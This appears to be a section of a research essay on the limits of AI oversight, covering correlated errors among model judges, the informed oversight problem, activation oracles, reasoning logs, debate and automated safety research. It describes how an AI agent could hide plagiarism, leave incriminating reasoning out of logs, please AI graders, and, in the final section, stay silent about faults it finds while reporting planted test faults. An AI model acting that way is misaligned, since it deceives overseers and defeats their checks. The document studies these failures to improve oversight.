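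Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them (an average correlation of 0.84). Some of this was deserved, since the more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen when a judge marks a wrong answer correct because it would have given the same one.

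Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The best models make few real mistakes, so faulty keys probably account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on a collection of more than 12,000 questions, which Goel and colleagues also used, and found 160 on which every model was marked wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same answer, which could be due to a shared misconception or a mistake in the key.

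A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also found strongly correlated errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). If errors were independent, 15 voters who were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

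None of these studies reports the correlation between two reviewers' misses when they look for hidden faults in code. A company could estimate it by planting 100 faults and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. If each misses 20 and both miss 12, the correlation is 0.5.

### The plagiarism problem

Even a reviewer with entirely different weaknesses may not know something the author knows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this the informed oversight problem. The overseer has to judge an action, but whether the action is good depends on information only the agent has.

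Christiano gives the example of plagiarism. Suppose an AI writer paraphrases a chapter from one of a million books in a library. An overseer just as good at writing and criticism would see the resemblance at once if it had both texts. But it can compare the paraphrase with only 1,000 of the books, so its chance of finding the source is 1 in 1,000. The writer needs no skill to name the book, because it has case knowledge.

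The login check presents the same difficulty. A tester who tries expired credentials at a random minute of the day has a 1 in 1,440 chance of picking the last minute before midnight. A reviewer that knows how saboteurs think may try that minute early on, so skill at deception can narrow the search. This skill helps much less with the library, because an overseer that knows how to disguise a borrowed chapter still doesn't know which book to open.

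Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a remedy proposed by Christiano, which is to reward an agent for the overseer's opinion of its action and add a bonus for an informative explanation. But an honest explanation can lower the overseer's opinion. Suppose a story earns 8 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the overseer knows it is copied, and a good explanation adds 3. A plagiarist then gets 5 points for confessing and 8 for saying nothing useful. With a bonus of 7, confessing would earn 9 points, but the overseer would have to distinguish an informative explanation from one that merely sounds informative.

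Another approach is to make the penalty for copying very large, to compensate for how rarely the overseer will find the source. If copying gains the writer 1 point and the overseer catches it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of more than 999 points means that copying loses points on average. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes a version in which the overseer receives a piece of advice that may reveal what the agent concealed. The proposal assumes that there is always some possible advice that would expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly understands the penalty. A writer that learned only from experience would copy about 1,000 stories, on average, before its first punishment. The overseer would also have to be extremely careful not to accuse honest writers, because an honest writer falsely accused once in 1,000 stories would lose as many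 points to penalties, on average, as a plagiarist.

#### Access to the writer's internal activity

An overseer might do better if it could inspect the writer's internals. In a discussion of *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, one participant suggested that a sufficiently more intelligent overseer could read parts of the writer's memory. Another doubted that the overseer would understand what it read, since nobody designed the writer to be easy to understand.

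Researchers have since read some of this information with probes, which Hollinsworth and colleagues used to detect hidden side tasks. But a model may overlook some of it when reading a model similar to itself. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but underdetected its own. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models that each had a secret word.

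This is a serious problem when a fresh copy of a model reviews that model's work. If the author has an odd habit, the copy has it too and may not regard it as odd. The copy knows from the inside how such a model behaves, but it may not know that a normal model behaves differently.

#### Records of how the work was done

A log of the books the writer opened would reduce the overseer's search from a million books to perhaps a dozen. For code, the equivalent is a record of every edit, test and search. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact and argues that researchers need tools for inspecting such runs and judging whether the results are useful.

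Chen and colleagues relied heavily on such records. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. One agent that kept rerunning the same method described this in its written reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which would have been hard to prove from the submitted code alone.

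However, logs don't capture everything. If the writer memorised a book during training, it can copy from the book without opening any files, and the log will show no sign of it. An agent that knows the overseer reads its reasoning may also leave out the incriminating part. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, so their results don't show how well logs would work against agents that were.

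#### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue about the work in front of a judge. This could help because checking an accusation is much easier than finding the flaw in the first place. For example, if one model names a book and page as evidence, the judge only has to compare two passages.

In a debate, the opponent still has to know which book to name. A fresh copy of the writer is no more likely to know than the overseer was. A copy that keeps the writer's memory does know the source, but unless it is rewarded for exposing the writer, it may have the same reason to keep quiet. Debate also can't correct a false belief that both debaters and the judge share, because none of them will challenge it.

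Discussion may improve people's judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Judgements they made with strong confidence agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 59% of the time before discussion and 68% afterwards. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. The samples were small (58 comparisons after discussion), and agreement doesn't prove that the researchers were right.

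### Producing research and judging it

Two August 2026 studies, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Baig and colleagues, allow a rough comparison between models' skill at producing research and their skill at judging it. Both matter for the proposal to have AI systems do safety research and check one another's results, though neither is about deception.

Models did very well at research that a computer could score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten failures to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents' best method improved on the untrained model for all ten, even on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents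 closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while people's ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck.

Models did much worse at judging research proposals. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently preferred one to the other by at least two points out of five. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 did not differ significantly from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

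The test happens to check the own-work claim, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It agreed with the researchers 45% of the time when asked to predict their preferences and 50% when asked for its own, so having written the proposals evidently gave it no great advantage in judging them. But Opus 4.6 had also helped to filter the proposals, discarding those it rated lower. It therefore already liked the remaining ones, which would make them harder for it to tell apart. With only 92 pairs, each score also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

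Some of the models' failures came from judging how well each proposal answered its research question, which the instructions told them not to do. They did this especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

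The 77% figure also overstates how reliable the human standard is. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In the comments on *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the researchers had spent about 10 minutes on each proposal. In an earlier informal trial, Baig and colleagues picked the best 2 of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round without saying who had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

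The agents could run an experiment, see a score and try again, while the judges had to predict a person's opinion from a short text. The contrast in their results has more to do with this difference in feedback than with the two skills, so it doesn't show that models produce research better than they judge it. A fairer test would let the judges run small experiments before deciding, or make the agents choose a single method without testing any.

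Lack of feedback is still a practical problem, because many important questions in AI safety can't be scored automatically. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the research agents is trying to sabotage the work. Correlated errors make this more likely. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in 10 million. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it 20% of the time.

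Copies of a model can converge on one approach. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery relied on the same basic technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. This is probably partly because the agents read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results. It would be prudent to count ten studies by copies of one model as considerably fewer than ten independent studies.

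Using AI judges to fill the gap could also reward the wrong skill, because a model could well learn to please an AI judge without learning what makes research good. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this is only one writer's impression.

### A reviewer that finds the fault and keeps quiet

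The reviewer failures discussed so far were unintentional, but a capable reviewer might also find a fault and choose not to report it, as Chaloner kept quiet about his method of casting blanks. A fresh copy of the author model is the most worrying choice of reviewer here, because if the author had a reason to hide the fault, the copy may have the same reason not to report it. Another developer's model is less likely to share that reason, though it could have other reasons to withhold the fault.

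A high score on planted faults doesn't rule out a reviewer that stays silent about some of the faults it finds. A reviewer with a 1% chance of staying silent about each fault has a 37% chance of reporting all 100 faults in a test (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it can tell the test from real work, it can report every planted fault and stay silent only about faults in real work.
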